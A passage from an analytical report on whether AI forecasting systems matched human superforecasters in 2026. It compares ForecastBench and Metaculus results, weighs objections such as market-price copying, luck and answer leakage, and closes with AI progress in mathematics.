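The test's human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters and members of the public answered a random sample of 200 questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test, reported that the superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best model (p < 0.001). The median public forecast came second, ahead of every model.

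To compare newer models with those superforecasters, ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty, which it estimates differently for the two kinds of question. For a market question it uses the market's own Brier score, on the assumption that a question was hard if the traders did badly on it. For dataset questions it fits a statistical model along these lines:

score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + dⱼ + error

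Here aᵢ depends only on the forecaster and dⱼ only on the question, so subtracting dⱼ from the score leaves a measure of skill that doesn't depend on which questions the forecaster answered.

An example with invented numbers shows how this compares people and models that answered different questions. Suppose that in 2024 the superforecasters score 0.08 and an old model scores 0.12 on the same questions. A year later, on a new set of questions, the old model scores 0.16 and a new model scores 0.14. The old model hasn't changed, so its worse score means that the new questions are harder by about 0.04. Subtracting 0.04 from the new model's score gives 0.10, which is 0.02 worse than the superforecasters' score.

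A frozen model is a good baseline because it doesn't learn, tire or lose interest. But each step in the series of comparisons adds some error, and the series gets longer every year.

### ForecastBench scores from GPT-4 to the parity report

In October 2025, the best model on the Tournament leaderboard was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. Its difficulty-adjusted Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, so the best model score had improved by 0.030 in two years and was still 0.020 behind the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues reported that the superforecasters had removed 68% of the error that comes from always forecasting 50%, and GPT-4.5 had removed 60%. The median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

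Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining about 0.016 points a year. At that rate, AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They had begun by asking who was right, the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to catch up, or the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two.

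The separate projections for dataset and market questions both gave earlier dates than the overall projection. This is probably because each one followed the best model for that kind of question, while the overall projection had to follow models that were good at both. OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions, and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions.

One caveat to the market line is that several models, including GPT-4.5, were mostly copying the market price that the Tournament leaderboard gave them. On the Baseline leaderboard, which gave no price, plain models were improving on market questions by 0.036 points a year. This was more than twice the rate on the Tournament leaderboard, although they started from worse scores.

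In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute opened the Tournament leaderboard to outside teams. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that three months later two of those teams' entries were tied for second place, behind the superforecasters. One was an early version of Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other came from Cassi, a company that builds AI forecasters. Both were 0.017 behind the superforecasters and ahead of the Institute's own runs of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

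Grok's score was 0.102, which looks slightly worse than GPT-4.5's 0.101 in October. It also implies a score of about 0.085 for the superforecasters, who had scored 0.081 in October and had made no new forecasts since. Their score probably changed because of the nightly updating. As more questions resolve, the difficulty estimates change, and so does everyone's score. A gap between two forecasters on the same day is meaningful, but scores from different months aren't exactly comparable.

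In March 2026 the Institute changed the scale to the Brier Index, on which a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford explains that a forecaster who gave 68.9% to a list of events that all happened would score 68.9. That makes the index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70. The new scale didn't change the rankings, and superforecasters still led on both kinds of question. Their lead was large on market questions, where, according to Good Judgment, they scored 80.3 and the nearest AI scored 75.8.

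The gap then closed quickly. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In early July, superforecasters were still first overall, with an index of 69.3. But Lightning Rod, another company that builds AI forecasters, noted that several AI systems were within the superforecasters' margin of error. In mid-July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. Cassi's newest system was the best AI overall and the first named system to beat the superforecasters' median on market questions.

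The evidence for parity with superforecasters is stronger for Cassi's system than for the other three. The Institute tested each system against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. If that were true, chance alone would put Cassi's system at least as far behind as it was about 41% of the time, compared with 16% and 15% for xAI's two entries and 14% for Google DeepMind's. All four figures are above the usual 5% threshold, so the test doesn't rule out equality for any of the systems, but xAI's and Google DeepMind's may well be a little worse than superforecasters.

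A preliminary leaderboard, which updates within about ten days and covers only dataset questions, already had 17 entries above the superforecasters. The top three were from a company called Torchcast. By September the best specialized AI was 0.1 points behind the superforecasters on the full index.

| Questions | Parity date projected in October 2025 | Projected in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
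| Dataset | June 2026 (95% interval November 2025 to April 2027) | June 2026 | AI level in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | August 2026 | One named AI ahead of the superforecasters' median in July 2026 |
| All | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) | Four entries statistically indistinguishable in July 2026; the best AI 0.1 index points behind in September |

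These are good forecasts. Cowen was right and Silver was wrong by a decade. The July announcement came four months before the projected date, but it used an easier standard, since a system becomes statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters before its score equals theirs. On the stricter standard of equal scores, a gap of 0.1 points in September fits a November crossing very well. However, the intervals were two years wide, so any date from early 2026 to late 2027 would have counted as a success.

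The projection may also have been right partly by luck. Bastani and colleagues had based their trend line on models with simple prompts and no access to news. The systems that reached the superforecasters' level used search and several models working together, and they closed the last 0.017 points in well under the year that the trend implied. Without those systems, parity would probably have come later.

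All of this still rests on forecasts that people made in 2024. The Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace a long chain of estimates with a direct comparison, but it doesn't appear to have published results by early December. Critics also dispute what the market scores measure. One of them, Dominus (2026), calculates in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster on the site had reliably beaten the market price it was shown.

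### Bots against Pros

Metaculus ran its first bot tournament in the third quarter of 2024 and now calls the series FutureEval. Developers enter their own bots and compete for $175,000 in prizes a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. They can improve their bots during the season.

The questions cover most of what people forecast on Metaculus, from elections and epidemics to business and space. In spring 2026 they included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. A little over half were yes-or-no questions, and the rest called for a number or a choice among several options. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after an hour and a half, so no person could keep up.

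Metaculus drew the Pros' questions at random from the bots' list and gave the Pros three days to answer each one. The bots answered the same questions in the last hour and a half of that period. For the bot team, Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on all the other questions, because choosing those that did best on the Pros' questions would have rewarded luck. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

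For an event that happens, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

and for an event that doesn't happen, the same formula uses the probabilities of "no". If the Pros say 75% and the bots say 60%, and the event happens, the bots score about −22. An average score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the Pros did to what actually happened. An average of −1 means about 1% less.

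| Season | Bot team's average score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 (worked out from the p-value) |

The first four rounds show no improvement. The bots did worst in the fourth, when the Pros' lead was so large that equally good teams would have had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it. Metaculus wrote at the time that no clear trend was emerging. The intervals are wide enough that the bots' true level could have been about −15 all year, with the differences between rounds due to luck.

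This is puzzling, because the models were improving on ForecastBench over the same period. Noise explains some of the difference, since a gain of a few points would have been hard to see with about 100 questions a season. The score also depends on the Pros, so the bots could have improved and still fallen behind if the Pros were improving faster. That is possible, since de Neufville says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Someone who followed only the Metaculus series in the summer of 2025 would have had no warning that the bots would draw level with the Pros within a year.

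*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the following year that the bots' score had risen from −20.03 to −1.25. The difference is about four times its standard error, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Metaculus held a bot tournament in autumn 2025, but the series has no comparison with Pros for that season, and six months passed between the end of one comparison and the start of the next. The bots may therefore have improved steadily rather than suddenly.

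The interval for spring 2026 is also less than half as wide as the one before it, though the number of questions barely changed (99, up from 93). The two teams' scores on individual questions must have become much closer. The bots and the Pros often gave quite different probabilities in 2025 but mostly agreed by 2026.

The Pros did better on 64% of the questions in spring, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, so the average came out almost even. In Metaculus's breakdown by question type, the bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but ahead on numerical ones (+3.47), where they had scored −23.2 a year earlier. The breakdown is weak evidence because there were only 27 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones.

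The bots' score against the Pros went from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer, a change well within what chance would produce (p = 0.784). The summer result is closer to zero but isn't stronger evidence of equality, because it is less precise than the spring result. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the Pros' summer lead, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. On the summer data alone, either team could really be ahead by about six points.

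The Pros looked stronger as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and the other came 12th, behind the bots GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas. In summer, Pros still took the top four places but only six of the top ten. Wilson doesn't treat the individual ranking as the main result because, as Metaculus explains, luck is likely to put some competitors in the wrong place when there are so many.

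The individual ranking also favors the Pros more than it appears to, because they could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question in the comments, while the bots could see none of this. The best Pro in spring was therefore partly drawing on the other nine, but the top bot worked without the other bots. When Metaculus compared the top bot alone with the Pro team, the bot scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 or better.

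Bigger bot teams did worse. Wilson reports that in the summer round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros. The median of a crowd is accurate when its members know different things and make different mistakes, and most of the weaker bots probably added mistakes but no new information.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting tournament open to anyone, and several bots have entered it. It lasts a season and has about 50 or 60 questions. Its rankings are easier to understand than head-to-head scores and have made more headlines.

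| Cup | Highest AI | A plain-model bot run by Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in June 2025 | 25th | The same bot, using OpenAI's o1 |
| Summer 2025 | Mantic, 8th | 37th, using Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Fall 2025 | Mantic, 4th | 23rd, using Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen, 3rd | 33rd, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Summer 2026 | 1st | |

When Mantic placed eighth out of 549, it became the first bot to reach the top ten, according to a press report quoted by the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2025). Ben Wilson, who runs Metaculus's comparisons of bots and people, advised readers to treat the result skeptically because the Cup had only 60 questions and most of the contestants were amateurs. Astral Codex Ten notes that two humans were still ahead of Preseen in the spring of 2026.

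On 20 August 2026, while the summer Cup was still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621. De Neufville counted five AI systems in the top ten. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

The size of the field makes these results sound better than they are. A contestant has to answer most of the questions to collect enough points for a high place, and most contestants don't. This gives bots that answer every question an advantage over people who don't have time to. The Gemini bot that came 37th in the summer of 2025 was in the top 7% of 551 entrants, but 37th place was below average among the 51 people and bots that had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

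A forecaster can't finish first in the Cup just by taking part. But one season of about 50 questions leaves a lot to luck, and de Neufville, who works with Preseen and has good reason to celebrate, compares the Cup to an exhibition match. The summer bot tournament covered much the same period, and the Pros' narrow lead there is a better guide to how AI compares with the best people.

### Plain models and specialized systems

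In these results, "AI" can mean a plain model or a specialized system. A plain model is one anyone can use, such as GPT-5 or Claude, given a short prompt and perhaps a single news search. A specialized system runs one or more of these models in a scaffold, a program that makes them search, reason in steps and combine several forecasts. Nearly all the systems that have matched the best people are specialized.

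Cassi's system is typical. It breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for each, and discards old or irrelevant articles. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a single probability. On market questions, if this probability is far from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. Bastani and colleagues found that this last step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the 0.017 gap then separating it from the superforecasters.

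xAI did much less. It gave its Grok model the question and the usual tools for searching the web and running code, had it forecast eight times, and averaged the answers. With that, it tied with Cassi in January 2026. xAI's entry is close to a plain model, and the result suggests that a strong enough model may not need much around it. By July, however, Cassi was ahead.

Metaculus runs its own plain-model bots to find out which models forecast best. It gives each one a news summary and a prompt of about 30 lines. In the prompt, Metaculus instructs the model to consider how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes, then to describe one way the answer could be "yes" and one way it could be "no". Metaculus also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly. The bot does this five times and combines the forecasts.

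At first, plain-model bots could compete with specialized systems. One using OpenAI's o1 won the bot tournament in early 2025, and one using o3 came second out of 96 in the next round. Specialized systems then moved ahead. The best plain-model bot came 14th out of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, when GPT-5.1 was the strongest model Metaculus tested this way. In the Cup placings in the table above, specialized systems likewise climbed from eighth to third, while plain-model bots stayed between 20th and 40th.

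On ForecastBench, the best specialized AI beats models with no special tuning by more than superforecasters beat ordinary people. Harford gives scores of 68.8 for the specialized AI and a little over 61 for the plain models. The ordinary human forecast scores 62.8, slightly better than the plain models. Models had ranked above the public in October 2025, but that was on the Tournament leaderboard, where they could see the market price. If Harford's figure is for models that couldn't see it, both results can be right, and a plain model without the market price is still only about as good as an ordinary person.

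Specialized systems don't have to come from large companies. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, runs several kinds of news search at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle each question. It gets its forecasts from commercial models that anyone can pay to use. Seven of the ten developers with the best bots that season were hobbyists.

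## Whether the tests show real parity

The Forecasting Research Institute announced probable parity on 16 July 2026. Eight days later, Good Judgment published a rebuttal, objecting that the human forecasts were two years old, that AI systems might be copying market prices, and that too many questions could be answered from a database. Other critics worry about luck and leaked answers. These problems affect ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments differently, so a flaw in one test doesn't necessarily weaken the evidence from the other.

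### A human benchmark from 2024

ForecastBench's human score comes from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Good Judgment objects that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news comes in, and teams consistently beat individuals in the Good Judgment Project's randomized trials. The 2024 score therefore probably understates how well superforecasters forecast under their usual conditions.

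A reader commenting on Bastani and colleagues' October 2025 results made the opposite complaint, that ForecastBench was unfair to AI because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that about eight superforecasters answered each question. The median of eight good forecasts is usually better than a typical individual forecast. But the complaint hardly applies to the parity result, because Cassi's system also combines forecasts from several models.

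The small number of human forecasts is a bigger problem than their age. According to Dominus, only 57 of the market questions the superforecasters answered had been resolved by August 2026. Those 57 questions make up half of the superforecasters' overall score. The other half comes from 521 results on dataset questions, and a single question can produce up to eight of those results because ForecastBench scores it on several dates.

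On the 57 market questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market price's, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354, so their true advantage could be almost nothing or twice as large as measured. Cassi's advantage over the market, measured on a different set of questions, was 0.0220. The two advantages differ by less than 0.005, which is far too little to show whether Cassi or the superforecasters are better.

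The age of the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts affects each kind of question differently. On dataset questions, ForecastBench has to link the superforecasters to current AI through a series of older models. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. Market questions don't need this link, because ForecastBench compares every forecaster with the market price on the same question. That comparison is fair as long as the market was about as hard to beat in 2024 as it is now.

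Dominus checked one way the comparison might have been unfair. A price near 50% is easier to improve on than one near 0% or 100%, so people would have had an unfair advantage if their questions had included more prices near 50% than the AI systems' questions did. Adjusting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006, in their favor.

Metaculus avoids most of these problems because its Pros forecast alongside the bots each season and discuss the questions with one another. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date, and wrote in July that the Pros had won every round "by a large margin". The margin was large in 2025, but the Pros led by only 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer.

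Metaculus's comparison has one of the limits that Good Judgment described. The Pros had three days for each question, and only their final forecast counted. Neither test measures how well people follow a question for months, even though frequent updating was the best behavioral predictor of accuracy in the human tournaments. A longer test might favor people, or it might favor bots, which can check the news every hour.

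### Copying the market price

On ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard, a forecaster can do fairly well on market questions by repeating the market price. GPT-4.5 did roughly that, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention this, and that nobody had checked whether the new leaders were doing the same.

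In August, Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the market price. For each forecaster, Dominus subtracted the price's Brier score from the forecaster's on every resolved market question and averaged the differences. By this measure, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

This comparison is harsher than it sounds, because ForecastBench scores forecasters against the price on the due date, which is about ten days newer than the one in the prompt. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Some of the 442 may therefore have beaten the older price and still scored worse than the newer one.

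Dominus also worked out what a pure copier would score. On market questions, ForecastBench's index is

100 × (1 − √(a + C))

where a is the forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's, and C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions. In August C was about 0.077. A forecaster who submitted the market price from the due date would have a = 0 and score 72.3.

| Forecaster or method | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
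|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Copying the older price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Plain models shown the older price | 68.1 |
| Plain models not shown a price | 51.5 |

Copying the market price can't explain how Cassi's system matched the superforecasters, because copying even the newer price would have left it more than four points lower. But copying does explain much of the progress further down the leaderboard. Plain models score barely better than guessing 50% on every question when they can't see the price, and 68.1 when they can. They would score even higher if they repeated the price unchanged.

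The superforecasters also saw the market price. One wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". On these questions, parity therefore means that the best AI and the best people are about equally good at improving a forecast that a market has already made. This is a narrower skill than forecasting an event from scratch.

C rose over the summer as new questions resolved. This lowered the superforecasters' index from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their advantage over the market stayed the same.

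According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times had an AI system forecast past US Federal Reserve decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep it from learning the outcomes, and compared its forecasts with market prices and superforecasters' forecasts. The AI matched the market but did not beat it. The newspaper concluded that the system, which relied heavily on market prices, "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

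Superforecasters have done better than the market. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites a Financial Times analysis that found them 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024 and 2025, and Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper as saying they also beat the market in 2023. If the AI was only as good as the market, superforecasters were clearly ahead of it on this subject.

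This is the best evidence against parity, but there isn't much of it. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered about 14 decisions at most, and markets are usually nearly certain of the result by the day of the meeting. The newspaper tested one AI system on one subject, which superforecasters had been following for years. A tournament with a hundred varied questions is better evidence about forecasting in general.

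If AI could identify mispriced markets, its developers should be able to make money by trading on its forecasts. But their reports of trading profits would be weak evidence of this ability, because developers who lost money have less reason to report it. A trading program can also profit by reacting to news a few seconds before others do, without forecasting better than they do.

An AI forecast can be useful to a trader even if it is less accurate than the market. Alur and colleagues built the AIA Forecaster at Bridgewater, an investment firm, and tested it on 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. But a mixture of about one-third AI forecast and two-thirds market price scored 0.106, better than either alone. The AI forecasts must have contained some information that the price lacked, and a trader could in principle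 profit from it.

### Luck among hundreds of entries

When hundreds of forecasters compete, a few will look excellent by chance. Of the 527 that Dominus tested, 437 were clearly worse than the market price before any correction for the number of tests. If none of the other 90 had a real advantage, about two should still appear to beat the price significantly. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median were the only two that did.

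Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system can be judged on their own because other people had named them before the analysis. This is fair for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi's system because it was already leading, and the August analysis included the results that had put it in the lead. The p-value of 0.004 therefore makes Cassi's advantage over the market look more certain than it is.

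For parity, however, Cassi's system only has to be about as good as the superforecasters, whose own advantage over the market is uncertain. It doesn't have to beat the market reliably. Luck is a more serious objection to the claim that AI has overtaken people than to the claim of parity.

The author's rough calculation shows how much it matters that Metaculus chose its bot team on separate questions, 198 of them in spring. A leading bot's average score in spring 2026 had a 95% interval about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. Among 100 equally good bots with independent errors, the highest score would by chance be about 2.5 standard errors, or more than five points, above the bots' true level. Real bots often make the same mistakes, which would shrink the effect, but it could still easily exceed the Pros' lead of 1.25 points.

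The winner of the Metaculus Cup faces no second test on new questions, which is another reason to give Cup results less weight.

### Tests on past events

In backtesting, researchers ask an AI about events that have already happened and try to hide the outcomes from it. This lets them run large tests quickly and cheaply without waiting for events, but the answers can leak to the AI in ways that are hard to notice.

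Alur and colleagues give the example of asking, as if it were still July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December. An innocuous search for analysis of Google's stock might return a page that reports the answer, even if the search is limited to older articles, because websites update pages and search engines often get their dates wrong. They cite Daniel Paleka and colleagues, who described in 2025 how hard it is to enforce such a date limit. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If someone asks whether an event will happen by 2040 and can already score the forecast in 2025, the event has almost certainly happened.

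In September 2024, Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety made the best-known early claim that AI had passed human forecasters, describing their bot, FiveThirtyNine, as superhuman. On 177 past Metaculus questions, its Brier score was 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Danny Halawi, who had led the study of a news-reading GPT-4 system earlier that year, tried the bot on other questions and could not reproduce the result. Critics suspected that wrongly dated search results had leaked later news to the bot.

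The claim would have been weak even without leakage. Phan and colleagues adjusted the bot's probabilities after the fact to improve their calibration, but not the crowd's. Before the adjustment, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

The AIA Forecaster is a much more careful attempt. Ten AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts. A supervising model looks for points where they disagree and runs more searches to settle them. A formula then moves the combined probability away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. The formula multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3, which turns 70% into about 81%.

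On the questions ForecastBench's superforecasters answered in July 2024, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.111 (lower is better). Alur and colleagues describe the two as statistically indistinguishable. On the 76 questions from prediction markets, the superforecasters were very slightly ahead, with 0.074 against the system's 0.075.

Here too the final adjustment made a difference, since without it a simple average of the ten agents' forecasts scored 0.114, slightly worse than the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues therefore tried the same kind of adjustment on the human forecasts. The AI stayed ahead even when they used the multiplier that helped the superforecasters most, so the objection to FiveThirtyNine's scoring doesn't apply to their result.

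To look for leaks, the researchers had another model flag suspicious search results and checked 502 results by hand, estimating that about 1.65% of all results contained information from after the forecasting date. The known leaks had little effect on accuracy. In a version without the supervisor and final adjustment, removing everything the model had flagged raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166.

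The audit leaves some doubt, because the model caught 16 of the 25 leaks in the hand-checked sample. With ten agents each running several searches, many more than 1.65% of the questions may have involved at least one leaked result. Alur and colleagues also tested the AI on markets that were still open in August 2025, where leakage was impossible. On the 64 that soon closed, the AI scored 0.100 and the market price 0.111. That is encouraging, but 64 questions are too few to distinguish the two, and no superforecasters took part.

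Leakage isn't a serious objection to the parity results of 2026, because both ForecastBench and Metaculus score forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. The AIA Forecaster's result has a different weakness. The AIA Forecaster answered its questions after the outcomes were known, but they were the same questions the superforecasters answered, so nobody had to estimate how hard they were. The same error is therefore unlikely to have produced both its result and Cassi's, unless that error was a weak human benchmark. Both comparisons use the same human forecasts from 2024, while the Metaculus result comes from different people.

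### Short questions with plenty of data

Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is harder to answer. Only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved by April 2026, and Good Judgment notes that these were mostly dataset questions and questions with the nearest deadlines. Some market questions are similar to dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's examples of market questions include whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics and temperature records give a forecaster much of the information needed to answer these.

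Many market questions are also nearly settled by the time anyone forecasts them. Dominus found that about half had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If one forecaster gives such an event a 2% chance, another gives it 5%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by only 0.002. A test with many such questions can make two forecasters look equal even if they would differ more on uncertain events.

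Metaculus's questions are more varied, but they are also short-term. Every question in the spring 2026 tournament resolved between January and May. Historical data would have been little help in forecasting whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May, which it was, but far more useful for forecasting the average US price of gasoline in April.

If parity depended on easy access to data, the bots should do best on numerical questions, and in spring they did. By this report's calculation from Metaculus's breakdown, the Pros led by about 2.8 points on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, compared with 1.25 overall. Good Judgment would expect this pattern. But there were only 72 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so a lead of that size could easily be luck.

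How much data is available on a question also depends on the forecaster. De Neufville says a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDF files. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Most human forecasters would have treated both questions as having little data.

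De Neufville now thinks judgment matters less in forecasting than he once did. He argues that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, while AI can do the analysis. If bots caught up this way, their accuracy is real and just as useful to someone who needs a forecast. But it is weaker evidence that they would choose well when more research couldn't settle the question.

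Good Judgment's objection therefore limits the claim of parity to questions that resolve within months and have a clear answer. The evidence barely covers conditional and long-range questions. Good Judgment also says language models haven't equaled superforecasters in its own client work, although it admits the sample is small.

### How small a difference the tests can detect

A test with few questions can miss a real difference between two forecasters. Metaculus warned against calling its spring result a tie, because 99 questions were too few to show that the teams were equal. The calculation below is the author's own estimate of how many would be enough.

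The bots' average score in spring was −1.25 against the Pros, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, or 3.62 points either side. Dividing 3.62 by 1.98, the usual multiplier for a sample of this size, gives a standard error of 1.82. Multiplying that by √99 gives the spread of scores on individual questions, about 18 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% threshold, a test needs about

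n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 18.2² / d²

questions. For a difference of one point, n is about 2,600. Metaculus has been comparing the teams on about 100 questions a season, so at three seasons a year it would need almost nine years. And 2,600 may be too low, because the summer scores were more spread out than the spring ones.

Detecting a difference of five points requires an n of only about 100, so the spring test was large enough to detect a gap of that size most of the time, but it would usually have missed a much smaller one. If one team says 70% and the event happens, a five-point difference means the other team said about 67%. A one-point difference means the other team said a little over 69%, which would rarely change anyone's decision.

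The author's calculation combines the two 2026 seasons, giving more weight to the more precise one. It puts the bots about one point behind, with a 95% interval from roughly four points behind to two points ahead. Metaculus's best estimates for 2024 and 2025 put them 9 to 20 points behind, so the bots have closed most, and possibly all, of the gap.

A large AI lead would be much easier to detect than a small one. If the bots kept gaining on the Pros at the 0.9 points a month that Alexander reports, they would be about ten points ahead within a year, and a single season of 100 questions would probably show it.

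## How far coding and mathematics were ahead

Bots did not gain on the Pros in 2024 and 2025, even as the models they ran on got much better at mathematics and programming. How long forecasting lagged behind those fields depends on which achievement in them one counts from, and by some counts it did not lag.

### Mathematics, from school exams to the Riemann hypothesis

In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), that was better than about 89% of the people who take it.

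GPT-4 did less well on competition problems. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had collected 12,500 of these from American high-school contests and tested some on people. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40% right, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. GPT-4 scored about 42%. Eighteen months later, OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that its new o1 model scored about 95%. Two people are a small sample, but AI had gone from about the student's score to above the medalist's.

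The olympiad itself is harder. The world's best school students have two days to write full proofs for six problems, and about a tenth of them win gold. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. No AI solved the sixth. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem in that year's olympiad. Cotra reviewed the prediction in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) and reported that several AI systems had scored a perfect 42.

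Olympiad problems are puzzles designed to be solved in a few hours. The research organization Epoch AI wrote its FrontierMath benchmark to be closer to research mathematics. When Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

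FrontierMath problems require a final answer that a program can check, whereas mathematicians mostly produce proofs. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes First Proof, a project that tested AI systems' proofs in June 2026. Ten mathematicians each supplied a question that they had answered in their own research but hadn't published, so no model could have read the solution. The organizers ran four systems with no human help, and 30 mathematicians vetted the results. The best system, from ETH Zurich, solved six of the ten problems. It used ChatGPT to write the proofs and chatbots from three companies to check and improve them. OpenAI's model, which had no such scaffold, came third. Three of the problems were not solved by any system.

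The score of six out of ten on First Proof slightly understates how well the AI did. People score ten by construction, because every problem came from someone who had already solved it, but it is unlikely that any of the ten contributors could have solved the other nine problems. A score of six fell short of the best specialist in each field but may have been beyond any single mathematician. The rules also excluded unreleased models and Google's specialized mathematics system. One of the organizers thought that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the published literature. Good Judgment says something similar about forecasting questions with little precedent.

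By then AI had also begun to answer questions that no person had answered. In May 2026, as Castelvecchi mentions, an OpenAI chatbot solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. By mid-August, according to Cotra's count, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs or counterexamples. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize.

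On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and a day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, usually after a single prompt.

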